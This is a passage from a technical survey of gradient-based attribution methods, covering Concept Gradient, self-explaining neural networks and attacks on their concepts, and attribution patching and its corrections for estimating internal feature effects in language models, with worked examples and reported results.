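Some later work has adopted the penultimate-layer result. Poché and colleagues study text classifiers, including one built on the language model Llama 3 8B. They use gradient times input on concept coefficients because of the 2023 theorem and because it takes little compute. They also test which concepts help a reader predict the classifier's answers, using language models in place of human readers. NMF performed best overall. The study extends the method to newer models but doesn't retest the theorem.

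Importance is easiest to compute exactly at the penultimate layer, but concepts are hardest to tell apart there. Fel and colleagues point out in *CRAFT* that a classifier has to bring all the images of a class together by the time it reaches the logits, and that different concepts get blended along the way. They used earlier layers to split blended concepts into finer ones. When they showed people an image crop and asked whether it fitted better with the finer group or the original one, about three quarters chose the finer group.

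## Concept Gradient and self-explaining networks: derivatives with respect to a concept

TCAV represents a concept as one fixed direction in a hidden layer, but many concepts don't correspond to a single direction. For example, the pixel changes that make one cell in a medical scan rounder may not do the same for a cell with a different outline. It is more natural to write such a concept as a function of the input, $g(x)$, that measures how much of the concept is present. Roundness can be computed with a formula, but for a concept like "hooked beak", someone has to train a second network on labelled pictures and use its output as $g$.

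But it isn't obvious what the derivative of a score with respect to $g$ would be, because the classifier takes pixels as input and we can't vary roundness directly while holding everything else fixed. Researchers have tried to get such a derivative in two ways. Concept Gradient calculates one for an already trained network. Self-explaining networks have concepts built in, each with its own weight, and a penalty during training pushes the weights towards the derivatives of the score with respect to the concepts.

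### Dividing by a gradient

If $f$ and $g$ both depend on a single number $x$, the chain rule gives the derivative of $f$ with respect to $g$ as $f'(x)/g'(x)$, as long as $g'(x)$ isn't zero. When $x$ is an image with thousands of pixels, $\nabla g$ is a vector, and we can't divide by a vector. In *Concept Gradients*, Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023) use the closest substitute, the *pseudo-inverse*.

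Suppose there are $m$ concepts, and their Jacobian $J$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. A small step $v$ in the input changes the concepts by $Jv$ and the score by $\nabla f\cdot v$. If $m=n$ and $J$ has an inverse, exactly one step, $v = J^{-1}\Delta c$, produces a given change $\Delta c$ in the concepts. The score then changes by $\nabla f\cdot J^{-1}\Delta c$, so its derivative with respect to the concepts is $(J^{-1})^{\top}\nabla f$.

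Pictures have far more pixels than concepts, however, so infinitely many steps produce the same $\Delta c$. Bai and colleagues prove that any smooth way of going back from concept values to inputs has a derivative equal to the pseudo-inverse $J^{+}$ plus a part that leaves the concepts unchanged. They drop the second part, which amounts to taking the shortest step. When no concept's gradient is a combination of the others', this gives

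$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = (J^{+})^{\top}\nabla f = (JJ^{\top})^{-1}J\,\nabla f .$$

For a single concept, $J$ has one row, $\nabla g$, and the formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla f}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}} .$$

Their argument for the shortest step uses an input with two numbers, the colour $x_1$ and the shape $x_2$, and the score $x_1 - x_2$. Raising the colour by 1 should raise the score by 1. If the step also raises the shape by $\alpha$, the score rises by $1-\alpha$ instead, which mixes in the effect of shape.

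If $g$ is linear, Concept Gradient equals TCAV's sensitivity divided by the length of the concept's weight vector. The two always have the same sign, but dividing by the length can change how concepts rank. Bai and colleagues give the example of a score $0.1x_0 + x_1$, with $x_0$ and $x_1$ as the concepts, and a hidden layer that stores $x_0$ at a hundredth of its size and $x_1$ unchanged. In the hidden units, the score is $10h_0 + h_1$. TCAV's sensitivities at that layer are 10 and 1, so it ranks $x_0$ first even though $x_0$ has the weaker effect on the score. Concept Gradient gives the true derivatives, 0.1 and 1, at both the input and the hidden layer.

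### When the score is not a function of the concept

Let $g = x_1x_2$ and $f = g^2$, at the point $(1,2)$. The gradients are $\nabla g = (2,1)$ and $\nabla f = (8,4)$, so

$$\mathrm{CG} = \frac{2\times 8 + 1\times 4}{2^2+1^2} = \frac{20}{5} = 4 .$$

This is correct, because the derivative of $g^2$ with respect to $g$ is $2g$, and $g=2$.

For the same concept, let the score be $f = x_1$. The points $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ have the same $g$ but different scores, so the score isn't a function of $g$ and has no true derivative with respect to it. With $\nabla f = (1,0)$, the formula still gives $2/5 = 0.4$.

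The number describes one particular step. The shortest step that raises $g$ by one unit, going by the slopes at $(1,2)$, is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and it raises $x_1$ by 0.4. Other steps raise $g$ just as much:

| Step from (1, 2) | Change in $g$ | Change in $f=g^2$ | Change in $f=x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), the shortest | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 4 | −1 |

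Each change is calculated as a slope times a step, so these results hold only for scaled-down versions of the steps. When the score depends on the input only through the concept, every route gives the same answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the route, and which route is shortest depends on the units of the inputs. If we measure $x_1$ in units a tenth as large, so that its value is 10 instead of 1, Concept Gradient still returns 4 for the score $g^2$, but its result for the score $x_1$ falls from 0.4 to about 0.02. Bai and colleagues list this dependence on the representation of the input as a limitation.

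A user can check for the problem by testing whether the gradients are parallel. They are in the first case, where $\nabla f = (8,4)$ is a multiple of $\nabla g = (2,1)$, but not in the second, where $\nabla f = (1,0)$. In the second case, the closest multiple of $\nabla g$ to $\nabla f$, as in a least-squares regression, is $0.4\,\nabla g$. The squared length of the remainder $(0.2,-0.4)$ is 20% of that of $\nabla f$. The score for a bird species surely depends on more than beak shape, so real classifiers will normally leave a remainder.

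The shortest step may also differ from the actual change in the hidden units when a concept changes. In the earlier example of a suppressor variable, the difference between the two hidden units is a perfect concept function, but the shortest step that raises it by 1 is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which also changes the noise. With the same score gradient as before, Concept Gradient returns $-0.05$, although adding the concept to a picture raises the score by 0.2. So replacing TCAV's straight line with a better concept function doesn't solve that problem.

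### A concept network made from the original

The concept network $g$ usually has to be trained, so the result also depends on its training. There may be many ways to tell from a photograph that a bird has a hooked beak. If the concept network relies on different evidence from the classifier, the two gradients will be nearly perpendicular and the concept will seem unimportant.

Bai and colleagues therefore build the concept network from a copy of the classifier. They freeze the copy's weights and retrain only the last layer to predict the concept labels. Then they unfreeze the next layer down and retrain, repeating this until accuracy on held-out images stops improving. They take both gradients at the layer just beneath the retrained part, where the two networks still have identical activations.

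This turns out to matter a great deal. In one test with bird photographs, they took the gradients at the pixels and checked how many of the relevant attributes appeared among the 30 highest-ranked concepts. When the concept network started from the weights of the classifier, an Inception V3, the figure was 87%. When it had the same design but started from weights trained on general photographs, the figure was 58%, although it still predicted the attributes with 92% accuracy, against 97%. Concept networks of two other designs gave 54% and 49%. (These figures are on a different scale from the main results below.)

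This may be because the copied network uses the same evidence as the classifier, as Bai and colleagues suppose, and so measures the concept as the classifier represents it. But the two networks may also have similar gradients just because they share weights. Either way, a good score on concept labels isn't enough to determine the derivative, because networks with similar outputs can have different gradients.

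### Birds, animals and heart attacks

The main experiment used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 attributes, such as eye colour and bill shape. Bai and colleagues trained three classifiers that identified the right species 76 to 80% of the time. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by Concept Gradient and, for comparison, by TCAV's sensitivity. For each species, they ranked the attributes by the share of photographs with a positive value, as TCAV does. They then measured what percentage of the species' human-assigned attributes appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would find about 27% of them. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

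| Classifier | Single photos, TCAV's sensitivity | Single photos, Concept Gradient | Species, TCAV | Species, Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG-16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

Concept Gradient does better in every row, by an average of 7.9 percentage points for photographs and 21.7 for species. The concept networks also recognised the attributes more accurately, at 79% against 70 to 73% for TCAV's linear classifiers.

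Very little of the improvement comes from the pseudo-inverse. On Inception V3, Bai and colleagues tried the dot product $\nabla g\cdot\nabla f$ without the pseudo-inverse's division by a squared length. It found 60.1% of the attributes for single photographs, against 61.2% with the division, and both versions found 78.3% for species. The species results had to be identical because they depend only on signs, which dividing by a squared length doesn't change. So the improvement must come from the concept network, either because it can represent curved concepts or because it starts as a copy of the classifier. Bai and colleagues criticise TCAV for measuring a correlation between gradients rather than the causal effect people want. For a score that isn't a function of the concept, their own measure is also a correlation, with a different scale factor.

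A more basic weakness of the experiment is that the human labels list a species' attributes, and a classifier need not use all of them. If a network recognised albatrosses by the sea behind them, a faithful ranking of bird attributes would do badly on this test. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the experiment is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The labels are also assigned by species rather than by photograph, so the concept network learns to predict a red breast even when the breast is out of view. It could do so by recognising the species first, and then its gradient would resemble the classifier's whether or not the classifier uses breast colour.

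Bai and colleagues also applied the method to 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 60 visible attributes. They checked the highest-ranked attributes for randomly chosen pictures and found no contradictions, such as "furry" for a whale. They reasonably describe this as a sanity check.

Their last case concerns 1,700 patients with heart attacks. One network uses 112 measurements and items of medical history, recorded by the time of admission, to predict whether a patient will die. Others use the same data to predict 11 complications. Bai and colleagues averaged the Concept Gradient of predicted death with respect to each complication and concluded that the scores largely agree with the medical literature. A second heart attack had the highest score, at 3.47, and chest pain after the attack had the lowest, at −1.40. Chronic heart failure scored 3.27, while TCAV gave it an average of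 −1.26, which has the wrong sign.

The agreement is uneven, though. A source quoted in the paper calls rupture of the heart muscle "usually fatal", but Concept Gradient ranks it fourth, at 1.62, behind atrial fibrillation, while TCAV ranks it first. Because the death network never receives the complications as inputs, the scores relate two predictions. The score for rupture shows how the predicted risk of death would change if a patient's data changed in the way that most efficiently raises the predicted risk of rupture, not how a rupture would affect the patient.

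### Correlated concepts

With several concepts, one can apply the single-concept formula to each or the full pseudo-inverse to all of them together. Bai and colleagues show that the results can differ greatly, using the score $x_0+x_1$ and the heavily overlapping concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The single-concept formula gives $1$ for $c_0$ and $1.1/1.01\approx 1.09$ for $c_1$, while the full pseudo-inverse gives $-9$ and $10$.

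The second pair gives exactly the right partial derivatives, though they look absurd, because $-9c_0 + 10c_1 = x_0+x_1$. Raising $c_0$ by 1 while holding $c_1$ fixed requires lowering $x_1$ by 10, so the score changes by $1-10=-9$. When the concepts are scored separately, nothing is held fixed. The shortest step that raises $c_0$ by 1 also raises $c_1$ by 1, so both concepts get credit for the same rise in the score.

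On the bird photographs, separate scoring ranked 61.2% of the labelled attributes in the top 30, while joint scoring ranked 34.5% there, not far above the 27% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues prefer separate scoring because it agrees better with people. That suits a user who wants a list of relevant attributes, but the test can hardly show which method is more faithful. If a species has two attributes that nearly always occur together, the labels include both, but joint scoring may well give one of them a negative value. Joint scoring can also magnify small errors in the concept networks. With 112 overlapping concepts, some gradients will nearly be combinations of others, which makes $JJ^{\top}$ hard to invert and can lead to large errors in the scores.

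### Networks with their own weights

A linear model needs none of this, because each weight is the derivative with respect to its feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, try to keep that property in a more powerful model. Their network computes a short list of concepts $h_1(x),\dots,h_k(x)$ and, in a separate branch, a weight for each one, and adds up the products:

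$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x) .$$

The explanation of an output is the list of concepts and their weights. The concepts can be the raw inputs, features chosen by an expert, or features that the network learns. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train the concept branch so that another network can reconstruct the input from a few active concepts. They present each concept to users through the training examples that activate it most.

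Unlike the weights of a linear model, these weights depend on $x$, which can make them meaningless without further constraints. Suppose the only concept is the input itself, $h(x)=x$, and its weight is $\theta(x)=x$, so the output is $f(x)=x^2$. At $x=3$ the concept's value and weight are both 3, but the derivative of the output is 6, twice what a weight of 3 would mean in a linear model. The two differ because the weight also changes with the input. With two inputs, the split between concept and weight is also arbitrary. The function $x_1x_2$ can be written as the concept $x_1$ with weight $x_2$ or as the concept $x_2$ with weight $x_1$, so two networks with identical outputs can attribute them to different features.

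The remedy is a penalty. If the weights were constants, the chain rule would make the gradient of the output equal to $J_h(x)^{\top}\theta(x)$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add the size of the mismatch to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla f(x) - J_h(x)^{\top}\theta(x)\big\rVert .$$

By the product rule, the full gradient is $J_h^{\top}\theta + J_\theta^{\top}h$, so the expression inside the bars reduces to $J_\theta^{\top}h$, the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. In the example, its norm is $|2x - x| = |x|$, which is 3 at $x=3$.

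If the penalty is zero and the concepts' gradients are linearly independent, joint Concept Gradient applied to the network's own concepts returns exactly the weights $\theta$. For $x^2$, where the penalty is not zero, it returns 6 instead of the weight of 3. If the concepts are the raw inputs, a zero penalty means that $\theta=\nabla f$ and that gradient times input sums exactly to the score, as in a ReLU network without biases. Training a self-explaining network only pushes the penalty toward zero, and a multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

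On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On data about criminal reoffending, a self-explaining network reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression.

### Steady weights and unsteady concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations to be stable, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They added slight noise to an image of a digit, which changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, and saw visible changes in the explanations from several standard methods. To measure instability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the worst case of

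$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\theta(x')-\theta(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert} .$$

For methods that explain raw inputs, the stability measure divides the change in attribution by the change in input. Self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods, which included gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a linear model to a network's outputs around one input). A stronger penalty generally made the weights steadier but somewhat lowered accuracy, although a mild one often improved accuracy. The search for worst cases used backpropagation for the self-explaining networks and a less thorough black-box search for the others, with 200 tries, or 40 for LIME, which if anything favoured the other methods.

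The weak point is the measure itself, which can rate a wrong weight as perfectly stable. For $f(x)=x^2$ with $\theta(x)=h(x)=x$, the ratio is 1 everywhere, but the weight $x$ is only half of the derivative $2x$. The ratio also counts only changes in the weights as instability, even though the concepts are the other half of the explanation. A larger change in the concepts increases the denominator, which lowers the ratio and makes the explanation look more stable.

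In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and attacked its concepts. They changed the pixels of a 9, by up to 0.3 each, to make its concepts resemble those of a 2 without changing the predicted digit. The attack worked, and the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concepts to an image of a different digit than an unaltered image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

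They ran the same attack on PrototypeDL, an earlier network that classifies a digit by its distances to 15 learned typical examples. Its weights are constants, so $\hat L$ is zero for every input and the network is perfectly stable by the measure above. On ordinary images, the nearest typical example nearly always belonged to the right class. After the attack, examples from the right and wrong classes were about equally near. One altered image of a 2 was closest to a typical 0, but the network still classified it as a 2.

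Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to change along with the concepts and don't explain why they didn't. If an altered 9 and a real 2 have nearly the same concepts but get different labels, the difference has to come from the weights. The weights come from a branch that receives the whole image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave that branch most of the network's capacity. A user can look at examples of each concept but has no comparable way to find out why a weight has the value it has. The weights' dependence on the whole image also limits the test of faithfulness in the original paper, which removes a concept by setting its weight to zero and measures the drop in the predicted probability. This deletes one term from the sum, but the same strokes in the image still influence all the other weights.

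Zheng and colleagues suggest training on attacked images or imposing a stability condition on the concepts as well as the weights. The attack is a worst case found by search, so it doesn't show that concepts change this much under ordinary noise.

The penalty is also hard to compute for large images, because it needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel at every training step. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) say in *C-SENN* that this restricts the original method to datasets of small images, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that they could not run it on their driving scenes. Their variants apply the penalty at a hidden layer instead, using features from an object detector. By the chain rule, the mismatch at the pixels is the mismatch at the hidden layer multiplied by the detector's Jacobian. If the hidden-layer mismatch is zero, the pixel mismatch is too, but the Jacobian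 can amplify a small one.

With this change, and a training objective that encourages similar concepts for scenes with the same label, their network learned to predict from about 17,000 driving scenes whether a car could go forward, stop, or turn left or right. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.618. A network trained on human concept labels scored 0.610, their earlier variant 0.539, and a plain network 0.367. The 21 learned concepts correlated little with the 21 human-labelled ones, such as "green light". Sawada and Nakamura inspected Grad-CAM maps to interpret the learned concepts. One seemed to respond to the right-hand side of each object, which they consider useful for deciding whether to turn right.

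## Attribution patching: estimating the effect of internal features in language models

TCAV and Concept Gradient require someone to choose a concept, and they measure a rate of change, which doesn't show how much a real change in the concept would move the score. Researchers who study language models can avoid both problems by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. They measure how much each internal feature changes between the two runs, then use the derivative of the score to estimate how much each change affects it.

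### Copying a feature between two runs

*Activation patching* measures a feature's effect exactly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A language model should prefer "are" to "is" after the first prompt and "is" to "are" after the second, so a suitable score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the value of every feature. They then rerun it on the first prompt, replacing one feature's value with its value from the second prompt and letting the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. If the score falls from 3 to 1, the patch has an effect of −2.

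Write $h$ for the feature's value on the first prompt, $h'$ for its value on the second, and $u$ for the score on the first prompt as a function of this feature alone. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = u(h') - u(h).$$

The feature can be a single neuron or the output of an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between token positions. It can also be the residual stream (the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output) or a connection between two components, called an *edge*.

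Patching is slow because every patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and layers of neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron values in the much larger Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all at ten passes a second would take more than eight years, and most studies average over many prompts.

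### One backward pass for every feature

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the exact effect with the gradient's first-order approximation, taking $h'-h$ as the step:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla u(h)\cdot(h'-h).$$

Attribution patching takes three passes, however many features there are. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $h$ and $h'$ for every feature, and one backward pass on the first prompt gives all the gradients. Activation patching with $N$ features takes the same two forward passes plus $N$ more.

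The formula is TCAV's directional derivative, with the actual change in the feature replacing the concept vector of length 1. If there is no second prompt and the researcher wants to know the effect of setting the feature to zero, then $h'=0$ and the estimate is $-h\cdot\nabla u(h)$, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks the features by the size of their estimates and then patches the top ones to measure their actual effects, which reveals any estimates that were too high. But a feature whose estimate is far too low won't be patched, so the error will be missed. The repairs below mainly try to prevent these false negatives.

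### Where the straight line goes wrong

The saturating function from earlier, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat after that. Suppose the feature has a value of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The slope at 2 is 0, so the estimated effect of changing the value to 0 is 0, but the true effect is −1. If the researcher starts from the second prompt instead, the slope at 0 is 1 and the estimate is $1\times 2=2$, but the true effect is 1. So the estimate can be zero or twice the true effect, depending on which prompt the researcher starts from.

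Kramár and colleagues found saturation of this kind in attention. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token by comparing a *query* vector with each token's *key* vector and passing the results through a softmax. When only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to −6, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.03.

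They fix the problem by computing this one step exactly. They calculate the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, and multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives caused by cancellation, which can occur when a feature raises the score directly but lowers it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01. To reduce such errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimates, and average their absolute values. In a 12-layer model where a single layer carries the whole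 indirect effect, this would raise the estimate in the example from 0.01 to about 0.10. The method requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

With both changes, the method is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important features with less computation than the alternatives, which included patching random groups of features, and AtP\* usually did even better. The correction for cancellation helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel by chance on one prompt rarely do so on another. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, where the changes are larger and a linear approximation is less likely to be accurate.

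### Averaging the slope, or replacing it

Integrated gradients handles the saturating function correctly. By completeness, averaging the slope along the path from $h$ to $h'$ gives the exact effect of patching any single feature. But computing this average separately for each feature takes several passes per feature, while patching takes one, so integrated gradients saves work only if many features share the same passes.

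Hanna and colleagues use the same model runs for every edge. They mix the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the resulting gradients for each edge. Five mixtures were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much computation as attribution patching. Even with infinitely many mixtures, the result would only approximate the effect of patching an edge, because the whole network changes from one mixture to the next, not just that edge.

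*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that sends a score back through a network using a separate rule for each type of layer. In practice, the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor that rescales activations in a normalisation layer.

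The RelP rule for activation functions shows why this can help. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. At an input of −1, the output is about −0.159 and the slope is −0.083, so the gradient predicts that raising the input to 0 will lower the output. In fact, the output rises by 0.159, to 0. The RelP rule treats the factor, which is 0.159 at this point, as a constant slope and predicts the correct increase. The match is exact because the patch ends at 0. For other patches the rule is only an approximation, and the same idea applied to ReLU would not fix the saturating function, because the unit's output and slope are both 0 at $x=2$.

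Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model reads text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the results of actual patching in eight models. For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The result for the neuron layers is hard to dismiss, although the comparison uses 100 prompt pairs from a few sentence templates, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size.

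### Ranking sparse features

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a list of important neurons often explains little. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time. The result is the same kind of sum as the one over concept vectors in image classifiers, with a constant $b$ and an error term $\varepsilon$ for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

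$$h = \sum_i c_i v_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treat each coefficient $c_i$ as a feature of the model and estimate the effect of patching it. They also treat $\varepsilon$ as a feature, to account for the influence of the unexplained part. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching was accurate for most sparse features but underestimated effects in the first neuron layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps.

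Keeping only the features with the largest estimated effects gives a *circuit*, a small part of the network meant to account for a behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 sparse features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sparse features, because a single error term is a whole vector with many times the capacity of a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance collapsed.

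They then used the estimates to repair a classifier that they had trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training texts, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could fit the data using either cue. They estimated which sparse features influenced its answers, and a person picked out the ones that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as those about gender. The second row of the table shows the results after they set these features to zero. All the figures are accuracies on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession, so a classifier that ignores gender would score 50% for gender.

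| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Chosen sparse features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier performs almost as well as one trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the estimates found most of the features that mattered, because the figure for gender would have stayed high if they had missed the gender features. The experiment depends just as much on the autoencoder and on a person being able to recognise the unwanted cue, which is easy when the cue is gender.

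### How close are the estimates?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements of attribution patching's error. In each of 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang measured the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects. As a percentage of the range of true effects, this error was between 7% and 69%.

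They also tried accounting for curvature at the starting point by adding the next term of the approximation, $\tfrac12(h'-h)^{\top}H(h'-h)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the feature. A variant splits the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one. The table compares these methods with integrated gradients, computed in ten steps along each component's own path. The "factual" prompts ask for a known fact, and replacing one token with a random word produces the second prompt.

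| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In the second row, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the curvature at its start is a poor guide to the rest of the way. (For the saturating function, it would do nothing at all, since the second derivative is zero at both 0 and 2.)

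In the factual rows, the last two methods nearly agree with each other but remain far from the measured effect, even though both must converge on the effect of the patch given enough steps. Most of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the intervention being estimated and the one being measured. If so, the largest figures in the study overstate the error of the linear approximation.

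Errors in the size of estimated effects matter less when the goal is only to rank components. Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 between attribution patching and actual patching. If there are no ties, the estimates put 68% to 86% of pairs of components in the right order. The highest correlation was for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, even though the estimated sizes there were off by half. The ranking can still be seriously wrong for individual components. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

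By Zhang and Wang's count, though, the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while patching the component exactly takes a single forward pass. If a researcher doubts an estimate, it seems simpler to measure the effect by patching.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, check some of the estimates by exact patching and use the results to improve the rest. They patch a small sample of neurons, chosen to cover large and small estimates, and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They do this because most of the errors on any one prompt tend to have the same sign. They use the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared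 with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. They reduced the error of average effects by more than three quarters on factual prompts but increased it by 52% for one model on IOI. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates was nearly perfect at finding the ten most important neurons on a prompt, without any correction.

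### From single effects to circuits

A circuit has to work as a whole, so researchers also test the selected components together. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the first prompt but replace every edge outside the circuit with its value from the second prompt. If $m$ is the resulting score, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on the first and second prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is

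$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'} .$$

A value of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full model's behaviour. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from attribution patching were useless until they included 1,000 edges, partly because the smaller ones left out the crucial edge from the input to the first neuron layer.

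Integrated gradients produced better circuits than attribution patching because it ranked roughly the top 50 edges more accurately. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the effects of patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Most edges hardly matter, so a mistake near the top harms the circuit far more than many mistakes further down.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) makes such comparisons easier by providing a common set of four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn by optimisation which components to keep did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of locating where a model represents a particular variable, sparse-autoencoder features were no better than neurons. This tempers the results of Marks and colleagues, although the two studies test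 different uses of the features.

Researchers then competed on the benchmark in a shared task, submitting either circuits of different sizes or a score for each component. The organisers measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. So gradient-based estimates remain competitive, but relying on a single set of them seems unwise.

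### Is patching the right standard?

All of these comparisons treat activation patching as the ground truth. This is the right standard in a narrow sense, because attribution patching approximates the effect of a patch. It is less clear whether that effect measures a feature's importance. On one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, where the model has to name the category a word belongs to, integrated gradients, which also approximates patching, found more faithful circuits than patching itself did.

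Patching can miss a feature's importance because it tests one feature at a time. Suppose the score is $\max(x_1,x_2)$, with both features at 1 on the first prompt and at 0 on the second. Patching either feature alone leaves the score at 1, so both get an effect of 0, but patching both lowers the score to 0. Language models contain backups of this kind. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which later components changed their behaviour to compensate for a patched one, which makes the patched component look less important than it is. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

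Patching can also put a model in a state that it never normally reaches. The crudest example is setting a feature to zero, which may be well outside the feature's usual range, so the model can break even if the feature was unimportant. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues prefer to use the feature's value from a second prompt. That value is realistic, but its combination with the rest of the model's state may not be. After a patch in the "keys" example, one component carries the signal for a singular subject while the rest carry the signal for a plural one. There may be no sentence that produces this mixture, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real sentences. The gradient at the first prompt avoids this problem by considering only tiny changes, but then it can't show what a full replacement would do. Blending two prompts also creates unnatural inputs.

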